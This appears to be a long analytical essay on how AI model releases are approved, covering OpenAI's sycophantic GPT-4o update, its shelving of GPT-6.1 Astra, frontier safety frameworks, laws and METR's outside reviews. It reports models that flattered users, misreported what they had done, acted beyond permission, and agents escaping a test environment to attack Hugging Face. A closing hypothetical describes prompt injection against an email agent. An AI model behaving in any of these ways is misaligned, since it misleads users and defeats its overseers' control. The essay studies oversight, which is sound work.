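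The Challenger and Nimrod inquiries show that a signed approval can conceal an unresolved disagreement, and that an independent adviser can sign without reading. They cannot show how often hurried or unread approvals lead to harm, or how many accidents a better procedure would prevent. They also cannot isolate the effect of when people learn that they will have to explain themselves, because neither case had a comparison group that learned this earlier or later.

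The testimony may be biased because witnesses were defending past decisions in public after people had died, which is a harsh form of post-decisional accountability. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-rings and that the concern was in the readiness record at every level, but the Rogers Commission found that the Challenger readiness reviews did not mention it. The investigators knew how the flight had ended, which exposed them to the curse of knowledge. A fairer study of the launch approvals would begin with the six earlier flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint, all of which returned safely.

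## Two OpenAI release decisions, in 2025 and 2026

The Challenger and Nimrod inquiries could question witnesses and read internal documents, but outsiders who want to know how a company approved an AI model usually have to rely on what the company tells them. OpenAI has publicly explained two of its release decisions. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some of its own testers had been uneasy about the update. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026 it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The 2026 decision is useful here because accident inquiries never examine a launch that a warning stopped.

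### The GPT-4o update

The April update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an additional training signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them to please them. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

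OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

The update generally did well in automated tests. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model felt slightly off.

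OpenAI therefore knew about the doubts before it released the update. It says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because trial users had responded well. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks.

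The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April: OpenAI rolled out the update.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
- Monday 28 April: It began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI reversed its decision, whereas participants in the escalation experiments sometimes stuck with theirs. But reversing was unusually easy for OpenAI because it still had the earlier version and users' complaints left little doubt about the fault. A company might have behaved differently if the evidence had been ambiguous and reversing had meant abandoning a year's work.

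### What the testers had to write

OpenAI has not explained what the testers had to write, who received it, or whether anyone had to answer their doubts before the launch. Whoever made the decision knew of the doubts, but may have learned of them from a signed memo or a passing remark. The vague phrase "slightly off" is the company's, and the testers may have been more specific.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, states that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI's own account supports only the weaker claim that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If managers had narrowed the testers' task, the remedy would be better instructions. But testers who chose their own focus may have noticed the flattery without recognising it as flattery, since flattery is partly a matter of tone.

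A duty to answer the doubts might have helped in either case. Someone would have had to ask the testers what felt off and get them to find examples. They could then have shown the model a hopeless business plan, for instance, and checked whether it praised the plan more than the earlier version did. OpenAI could presumably have postponed the launch for a few days to find out more, although it presents the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update.

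### How much weight an informal doubt deserves

A vague doubt can still be good evidence if testers have it much more often about faulty updates than about sound ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of updates make a model too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of these and 15 per cent of the others. Their unease is four times as likely when the update is too flattering, so it raises the chance of that fault from 10 to 31 per cent:

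prior odds of 1 to 9 × 4 = 4 to 9

One might expect a successful user trial to bring the figure back down. But people often like flattery. If users prefer 80 per cent of the flattering updates and 60 per cent of the others, a good trial result makes flattery slightly more likely:

4 to 9 × 4/3 = 16 to 27, or 37 per cent

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's trial did have this weakness. The company had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the measures in its A/B tests. A good result may have meant only that the training had made the model more pleasing. The trial was therefore a poor check on the testers' doubts, even though it involved more people and produced numbers.

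The case for trusting the testers is weaker if they often feel uneasy about sound updates. People who know a model well may find any change in its manner slightly wrong. If testers felt uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 60 per cent of sound ones, their unease would not help the company distinguish between the two. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about earlier updates. A company could find out by recording its testers' impressions of every update, including those that caused no trouble.

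After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality would count as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly and the user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes would give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not promise that anyone would have to reply to those doubts, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it values the testers' judgement more.

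### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI had further reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, as OpenAI explained that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. There was also early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some model work, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was revising its framework for severe risks.

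OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a new set of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend, and "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits of what users had authorised. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

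OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped this plan because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

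The model was also better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A test that counted only finished tasks might have rewarded the trait that worried the researchers, much as the GPT-4o trial rewarded flattery. But in 2026 OpenAI also had tests that penalised unauthorised behaviour.

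News reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company intended to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead. Many of the reports have the same origin, so there are fewer independent accounts than articles. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), for example, relays the Journal's story.

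### Who set and applied the standard

OpenAI had announced its alignment tests at least 25 days before the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not invent the whole procedure to justify that decision. But it does not appear to have published the score the model needed or the score it received. Jain said the model did not quite meet "the bar", which could have been a number set in advance or a judgement that staff made after seeing the results.

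Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests a third possibility, a rule that a new model must not be less safe than the last one. This rule would be hard to bend, because the earlier model's results already exist. But it would allow any fault in the earlier model to persist indefinitely. If the company also tolerated small declines, they could add up in the way Vaughan described at NASA. For example, if dishonest answers increased by 5 per cent at each of five releases, the overall increase would be 28 per cent.

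The researchers who tested the model raised the concerns, but OpenAI has not said who they were, how many agreed, or whether anyone argued for release. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed the blocking tests before staff began using it. If it had, the later testing may have been stricter or found something those tests missed.

It is also unclear who made the final decision. Jain explained it but did not necessarily make it. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed company leaders to approve or reject an advisory group's recommendations on safeguards, but OpenAI has not said whether it used that procedure for this decision.

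OpenAI's later publications do not settle these matters. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the shelving, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. The proposal concerns training, not release, and OpenAI was still working on a framework for it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, places alignment testing at the stage when staff begin using a model internally, but this description was written seven weeks after the decision and is weak evidence of the rules that applied at the time.

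OpenAI continued to test for deception. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the related model GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the models that followed, has a section called "Blocker Deception". One would need both models' results on the same tests, and the pass mark, to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.

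### The five moments in each decision

The table describes both cases at each of the five moments in an approval. "Not public" means OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the information.

| Moment | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Not public whether testers expected to justify their views | Blocking tests announced by 3 September; not public whether anyone expected to justify a verdict |
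| Evidence | Good automated tests and user trial; some testers uneasy | Greater capability; worse results for honesty and staying within authorised tasks |
| Reasons | Not public what anyone wrote before the decision | Not public what anyone wrote before the decision |
| Commitment | Launch began on 24 April; earlier positions not public | October launch planned; decision against it public on 28 September |
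| Explanation | Two company posts, the later one on 2 May | Jain's interview and statement |

Neither case shows whether early notice improved anyone's judgement, because nobody outside the company knows when the reviewers learned they would have to explain their decisions. It is also unknown whether they formed their reasons before or after committing to a decision.

The documents show that OpenAI had no test for flattery in 2025 but had tests for the faults it found in 2026. This could explain why the concerns prevailed the second time, since managers may find it easier to dismiss a feeling than a poor test result. However, the faults also differed in seriousness. OpenAI had expected the 2025 update to be subtle, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra could take unauthorised actions, and the company had just dealt with a serious incident involving its agents.

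The audience had changed too. After the public pause in August, a researcher who raised a safety concern in September could expect at least some of OpenAI's leaders to welcome it, so the acceptability heuristic may have favoured caution. OpenAI also faced pressure to release the model, because it had a launch planned and, as Axios reported, was preparing for an expected stock-market listing. The decision to shelve the model may have been right, but it does not show that the reviewers reached their view independently.

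### Explanations after the event

All of OpenAI's public explanations for these two decisions are post-decisional, because it gave them after it had acted, knowing that users, journalists and regulators might judge them. The explanations may still be true, but some parts deserve more trust than others.

OpenAI called the GPT-4o release "the wrong call", but a company can admit one error without admitting others. In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' doubts, which it disclosed in a post on 2 May. It may not have finished investigating when it wrote the earlier post, or it may have been reluctant to admit that staff had sensed a problem before the launch, and the posts don't show which.

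The disclosure is credible because OpenAI had little reason to invent something that made it look worse. OpenAI's interpretation of the testers' doubts is less certain. By May, when it concluded that the testers had been "hinting at something important", it already knew about the flattery. That judgement may reflect the curse of knowledge, since "slightly off" sounds much more like a warning in hindsight.

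The explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra makes OpenAI look careful, but nobody can check it against how the model behaves with the public if the company never releases it. Beaumont also noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies faced pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. The timing may be a coincidence. Dated test results and researchers' notes from before the decision would be better evidence of why OpenAI held the model back than its later statements.

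## What AI companies and laws require in writing before release

OpenAI has not explained who wrote what before its two release decisions, but OpenAI and other developers have published general rules for making such decisions. The European Union and some US states also require developers to put part of their safety reasoning in writing. These rules partly determine whether a reviewer writes down her reasons before committing to a view or only after the company has decided.

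### Three company frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that describes capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each framework also sets out how the company will respond when a model reaches one of these levels.

OpenAI's latest published Preparedness Framework appears to be the second version, dated April 2025, although the company was revising it in 2026. Under it, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and The Decoder describes these reports as the basis for approval decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports, recommends a decision and gives its reasons. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

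In August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes test results from the previous few days and says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Under this wording, anyone who thinks the model is safe has to show it. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail.

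Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main document is the Risk Report. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues then check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

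Sending the feedback with the report guards against one of the failures before the Challenger launch, when the director of Marshall saw a signed fax but none of the engineers' objections. However, the policy does not require anyone to answer the feedback, so the executives could approve the report without recording why they thought the critics were wrong.

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. The February 2025 version required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached a critical level. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The commentary welcomes the stricter security rules but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability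 to outsiders.

In the table, "not stated" means that the framework does not specify an answer. "Unclear" means that neither the overview of Google DeepMind's framework nor the commentary gives a definite answer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the evidence report | Staff | In-house experts | Unclear |
| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Corporate governance body (2025 version) |
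| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Corporate governance body (2025 version) |
| Who can object | Advisory group, staff and board | Staff, anonymously if they wish; the trust can request outside review | Unclear |
| What the company publishes | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions | Reports on some models; unclear what it must publish |
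| Are thresholds fixed before testing? | Capability levels, yes; also marks for automated tests, which the framework does not list | Capability levels, yes; deciding tests, no | Capability levels, yes; tests unclear |
| Do reviewers know the leadership's preferred date or outcome? | Not stated | Not stated, but most models in a Risk Report are already public | Unclear |
| Do reasons precede the verdict? | Yes | Before approval of the report, but often after release | Yes, for models at a critical level (2025 version) |
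| Do outsiders see the argument before release? | Optional | Not required | Unclear |

### How firm the thresholds are

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually specific. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also meets it if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubled progress would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

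The company still has to decide whether a model has reached that level, and it admits in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine this. A reviewer may therefore know the threshold in advance but choose the decisive evidence after seeing the results. This could allow the predecisional distortion found in auditors.

The thresholds can also change. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic clarified the research threshold in April and revised the one for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Five versions of the policy took effect between February and July. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic also publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can compare them. But a threshold protects against wishful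 thinking only if nobody can change it between testing a model and judging the results, and the policy does not forbid such changes.

Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones.

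If the argument that "others will do it anyway" plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. An additional check is sensible here because people could give that reason for almost any release.

### Reports about models that are already public

Anthropic's policy does not keep the people who write a Risk Report from learning what the leadership wants, and in most cases they could hardly avoid knowing. The reports appear on their own schedule and cover models the company has already released, along with some it uses only internally. A writer who finds a serious problem is therefore questioning a decision that the chief executive has already made.

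As an exception, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a new public model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. Developers also publish system cards at release, but the most thorough written argument, which is the one outsiders review, usually comes later.

Companies do not always defend their earlier safety verdicts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Anthropic also disclosed the contractor chats, which had gone on for eleven months. A company that only wanted to justify itself would probably have left both out. Still, the disclosure came too late to prevent the lapse.

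Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers compliance, not whether the decisions were good, so it has the weakness Haddon-Cave saw in audits of safety cases.

### An outside review of Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 was the first it published under version 3 of its policy. One section argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed that section. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

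The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR saw the survey questions, summaries of these follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. It also drew on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. It had several objections:

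- Someone who chose the lowest answer might have meant 1 per cent or 49 per cent, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's own experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.
- The survey's title and headings suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.
- AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for instance if people still chose the direction and AI did everything else.
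- Anthropic had not argued properly for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields.
- One of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

METR treated the follow-up conversations as a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries. But the design has the same flaw as requiring people to give reasons only when they override a machine. Only employees who gave a worrying answer had to explain it, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the reassuring direction.

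METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Its own testing persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. This public use is better evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, because the model, unlike the aircraft, had not changed. But that evidence became available only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

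The review led to proposed corrections to the report's text but could not affect the release decision, which had already been made. METR expected Anthropic to state that one person had not answered directly, and to add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements. It removed those two objections from its updated review, but it finished that update before seeing the revised report, so its reviews do not show whether Anthropic made the changes.

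METR deserves credit for also publishing the original review and recommending that people read that one. The main text of the updated version rates Anthropic's presentation of the evidence as sufficient, and only a footnote and an appendix mention the person who never answered directly.

### How much time and access outside evaluators had

METR began that review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished on 27 April. Its other work for Anthropic in 2026 ranged from a quick test to something close to a staff job. The table compares five pieces of work. An API is an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model.

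| METR's work in 2026 | Timing | What it could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report, automated research | After release | Non-public documents and correspondence | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Before release | API access and a little additional information | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Before release | API access for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the summary |
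| August Risk Report, misalignment | Published in October | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Published in November | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact; removed most of the most informative evidence |

The two evaluations before release were the least thorough. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but too few were hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged, partly from what Anthropic told it, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests itself. An evaluator that relies on the developer's information can usefully check whether the developer's account is plausible, but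 this is not an independent measurement.

Reviewers of the misalignment section had a different limitation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say it was based solely on the company's internal report. They could therefore judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but could not look for evidence it left out. They made small changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change their conclusions.

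Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. This matters because a developer with a veto can prevent the public from learning that a reviewer disagreed.

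The first major result of this access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern if one worries about the pace of AI. Still, readers cannot check the reasoning themselves and have to trust METR's judgement, which is an improvement on having to trust Anthropic's.

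According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public Risk Report of August stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version, which the public could not see, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

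Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave different impressions. A writer whose audience cares about a threshold has a reason to report which side of it she is on and leave out how close she is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so which side the company was on was disputed even though the threshold was a fixed number.

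Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to share its assumptions, or learn early which conclusion their colleagues hope for. In Wilks's study, auditors interpreted evidence differently once they knew a partner's view. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company, which reduces financial bias but addresses neither of these problems. Nobody appears to have tested whether embedded evaluators become more lenient.

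### What the law requires before release

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU. Legislation now also influences what companies publish. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice.

The EU code is for developers of general-purpose AI models, whose duties are separate from those in Article 14 of the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models have legal duties under the Act whether or not they sign, and the code is a recognised way to meet them. Signatories write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold, and how the company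 decided to proceed.

Of the documents described here, the Model Report comes closest to what the accountability research favours. Developers know before they test a model that a well-informed outside body will read their reasons, and they have to name the conditions that would undermine those reasons. Tetlock and Mellers recommended something similar for intelligence analysts. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The developer only has to submit it by the time the model goes on the market, so the Office may start reading after the company has committed to the release. Under some conditions, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

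California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, amended to be closer to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before the public can use it.

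| | Must exist by release | Comes into play after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Safety framework; Model Report, at least in interim form | Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Published framework; published report on the model | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
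| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Published framework and model information, broadly as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours; penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The documents in the middle column give a company's staff early notice that they will have to explain themselves, but not necessarily to anyone who can stop the release. At an audit firm, a second partner can hold back a financial report by refusing to approve it. No regulator can do the same to a release under these three sets of rules, so only the company's own executives and board can refuse. The laws also do not require that someone other than the people who want the release write the reasons, or that the reasons be written before the company sets a date.

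Under California's SB 53, a developer can break the law by departing from its own published framework. This makes the company's promises more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less or to describe its thresholds vaguely. Nobody has yet shown whether frameworks have become vaguer since the law took effect.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face that July. The suit is an example of accountability after harm, and no court has yet ruled on its allegations. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned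 of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI had told the public beforehand. The attorney general alleges that the company repeatedly gave misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures might count different kinds of event.

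OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards.

The attorney general could sue without a special AI law by relying on a general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2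 × $2,500). A court might count violations differently, but at that total the orders would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a court will have to judge that claim knowing that the attack happened. Kennedy's auditors could not disregard what they knew about an outcome, even when they had to justify themselves. Test plans and risk assessments from before July would best protect both sides against hindsight, because they would show what OpenAI's staff expected and whether anyone had objected. According to the complaint, the company has so far given investigators mostly public information and redacted communications.

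The attack also happened during testing, so a report required at release would have come too late. SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Anthropic's policy also covers some internal models, and its August report describes how the company reviews models before staff start using them. For a red-teamer working with an unreleased model, the approval to begin the test may matter most.

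## A sign-off procedure for red-teamers, auditors and deployment reviewers

Company frameworks and laws determine which documents must exist by the time a model goes on the market. They contain little guidance on how an individual reviewer should reach her verdict, so each company has to work that out itself. The table gives a six-step procedure, with the evidence for each step.

"Tested directly" means researchers have run experiments with people checking an AI system's output. "Carried over" means the experiments involved other work, such as auditing or forecasting. Nobody appears to have tested all six steps together, or any of them on people who approve AI models for release.

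| Step | Evidence | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before reviewers see any results, the company tells them plainly that they will explain their reasoning to a well-informed panel whose views they do not know | Carried over | The murder-trial and personality experiments |
| 2. Reviewers write down what result would change their mind | Carried over | Stopping rules for managers of failing products |
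| 3. They read the evidence separately, before they learn what a manager or an AI system concluded | Tested directly for AI advice, with mixed results; carried over for managers' views | The face-matching experiment; Wilks's auditors |
| 4. They write reasons for and against release | Carried over | The 1989 experiment on political opinions |
| 5. They give a verdict and a probability, which stay sealed | Carried over for the probability; untested for the sealing | The forecasting tournament |
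| 6. An uninvolved panel questions them, and they may then change the verdict | Untested | The nearest practice is a second partner's review of an audit |

Tetlock and colleagues found that people who have taken a position and expect to discuss it tend to defend it. The reviewer's verdict therefore stays sealed, and the panel sees only her evidence and reasons. If the panel's questions change her mind, she can replace the verdict without anyone seeing her back down. This protection is limited because her reasons will often reveal which way she leans.

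### One release from notice to verdict

Suppose a company has built Larch, an AI model that reads users' email and carries out tasks on websites. The company worries most that a stranger could hide instructions in a web page or a message and get Larch to send out a user's private data. Karim is the company's red-teamer, Helen is an outside auditor, and Ruth is the deployment reviewer, who can stop the release.

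Before testing starts, the head of safety meets all three and tells them they will each have to explain their reasoning to two people who understand such attacks and have not worked on Larch. The company will draw the two names by lot after the reviewers hand in their reasons, so nobody can find out beforehand what the panel thinks. The head of safety holds a meeting instead of sending an email because some participants in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* overlooked a notice that arrived with their case papers.

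The head of safety also tells them that the company would accept up to nine needless delays to prevent one leak within 30 days of release. If p is the chance of such a leak, Ruth should refuse when:

9 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 10 per cent

Ruth expects to approve Larch. She writes that she would change her mind if attacks could plausibly succeed as often as once in 200 attempts. The company has planned 400 automated attacks, and she works out how likely it is that all of them would fail even if the true success rate were that high:

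- With 400 attempts: 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent
- With 600 attempts: 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent

A clean result from 400 attempts would not be enough to reassure the reviewer, so she asks for 600 before seeing any results. If she had asked after seeing 400 clean results, the product team might have accused her of changing the standard.

All 600 automated attacks fail. Karim manually hides instructions in email attachments and succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts. The product team and an AI system each write a summary that begins with the 600 failures. Ruth and Helen each read the raw results before opening either summary. Ruth notices that the automated attacks used only web pages, so their failure is no evidence about attachments.

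Ruth writes her reasons for and against, estimates the chance of a leak at 30 per cent, and seals her decision to refuse approval. The panel then asks her what would happen if the company released Larch without access to attachments. She had not considered a partial release. She also doesn't know whether Larch could open the same files through a link to online storage, so Karim tries 60 attacks using such links, and 2 succeed. The company switches off access to both attachments and online storage, and checks that Larch can no longer open the files. Ruth lowers her estimate to 6 per cent and approves the restricted version.

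Karim still objects. He thinks attackers will find another way in unless the company repairs the underlying fault. Ruth records his objection in his own words. She replies that her 6 per cent estimate allows for this possibility, and that the company will withdraw Larch if outside testers find another way in. The executives receive the approval, the objection and the reply on one page. In six months, someone else will decide whether to renew the approval.

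The panel's question made Ruth lean towards release, and if Karim is right, that was a mistake. Questioning can lead a reviewer to drop a correct refusal as well as a wrong one, which is one reason the panel needs people who understand the danger.

### What each person signs

The three reviewers know different things, so they should not sign the same statement.

| Role | Signed statement about Larch |
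|---|---|
| Red-teamer | "I made 40 attempts through attachments and 60 through links, all in English. Five succeeded. I did not test calendar invitations or voice messages." |
| Auditor | "I compared the results with the company's published rule on private data. I had access for ten working days and could not see incident reports from internal use." |
| Deployment reviewer | "I approve release without attachments or linked files. I put the chance of a leak within 30 days at 6 per cent. Karim objects, and I have attached my reply." |

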